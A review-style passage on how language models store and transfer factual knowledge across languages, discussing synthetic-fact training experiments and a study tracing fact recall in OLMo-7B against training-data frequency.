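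Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*. They trained small models, most with about 2 million parameters, on invented facts about people's births and deaths, written in two artificial languages. The models recalled more than 99% of the facts in the language they had learned them in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. Models a tenth or ten times the usual size gave similar results.

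The training data mattered much more. If Spanish texts mention Madrid more often than other texts do, recognising Spanish helps a model guess a person's birthplace before it has learned about that person. Blum and colleagues varied how much the language revealed about the answer by changing how similar the frequencies of cities and years were in the two languages. More similar frequencies improved transfer, even when the training data stated no fact in both languages. Writing a language in capitals, which made it easier to recognise, reduced transfer.

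Models with poor transfer went through an early phase in which their states were more similar for different facts in the same language than for the same fact in both languages. This suggests that separate representations do not necessarily merge later, even with much more training. It is also evidence against limited capacity as the main cause of sharing in these models. But all the models could memorise the facts easily, so capacity may never have been scarce, and the researchers compared whole states rather than neurons. None of these studies trained models of several sizes on the same natural text and compared the overlap of their concept neurons with chance at each size, which would be a better test.

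### How a model acquires facts in several languages

A model could use the same concept neurons across languages and still learn each fact separately in each language. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the training of OLMo-7B, a model trained mostly on English. They could search the training text and count the documents that contain both a fact's subject and its answer, but they did not study neurons.

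Accuracy in English reached about 80% after 50,000 steps, or 209 billion tokens, and then barely improved. Accuracy in Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off within the first 2,000 steps, far below English. Accuracy continued to improve in French, Spanish and Catalan, and also in Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet. It levelled off early in Greek, which has its own script, even though Greek is related to English.

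Frequency was the best predictor of recall. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was weak at step 10,000, 0.95 at step 30,000 and 0.93 at step 400,000. These figures exaggerate how well frequency predicts recall of any single fact, because each probability is an average over many facts. Liu and colleagues also tried a simple rule, which predicts that the model will recall a fact if its frequency reaches a threshold. For each language, they chose the threshold that made the rule most accurate.

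| Language | Threshold, in documents | Accuracy of the rule | Facts recalled below the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 63% | 384 |
| Greek | 483 | 84% | 190 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |

The rule's 84% accuracy for Greek is less impressive than it looks, because always predicting failure would also be fairly accurate in a language where the model recalls little. The rule is wrong about roughly 192 facts, and 190 of these are facts below the threshold that the model recalled. It therefore almost never predicts recall for a fact the model fails to recall, probably because it predicts failure for most facts.

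Liu and colleagues attribute the model's recall of facts below the threshold mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts are usually frequent. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, the model already recalled more than 60% of these facts by step 20,000. Recall was bound to reach 100% at step 400,000, because the researchers selected facts that the model recalled correctly at that step, but the early rise suggests that any transfer began early.

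Many of these facts concern a subject's continent or religion. Such questions have few possible answers, so the model may have guessed some of them, as mBERT did with facts that had no source in its training data. Transfer covered more kinds of relation in languages that use the Latin alphabet, where names are often spelled the same as in English or almost the same.

The model's internal states offer some evidence against guessing. After about 50,000 training steps, its states for a prompt and the English version of that prompt were more similar for rare facts it recalled than for rare facts it got wrong. Liu and colleagues excluded facts whose answers are spelled the same in both languages. The difference could still come from the type of relation, if prompts about continents, for example, are both easier to answer and more similar between languages. Comparing recalled and unrecalled facts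 within a single relation would rule this out.

The frequency counts could also help test whether a model uses the same stored facts across languages. Among facts that are equally frequent in Greek text, frequency in English should help predict recall in Greek if prompts in both languages draw on the same stored fact, but add little if each language has its own copy. However, a fact that is frequent in English probably has a well-known subject, so the test would also have to account for how often the subject's Greek name appears.
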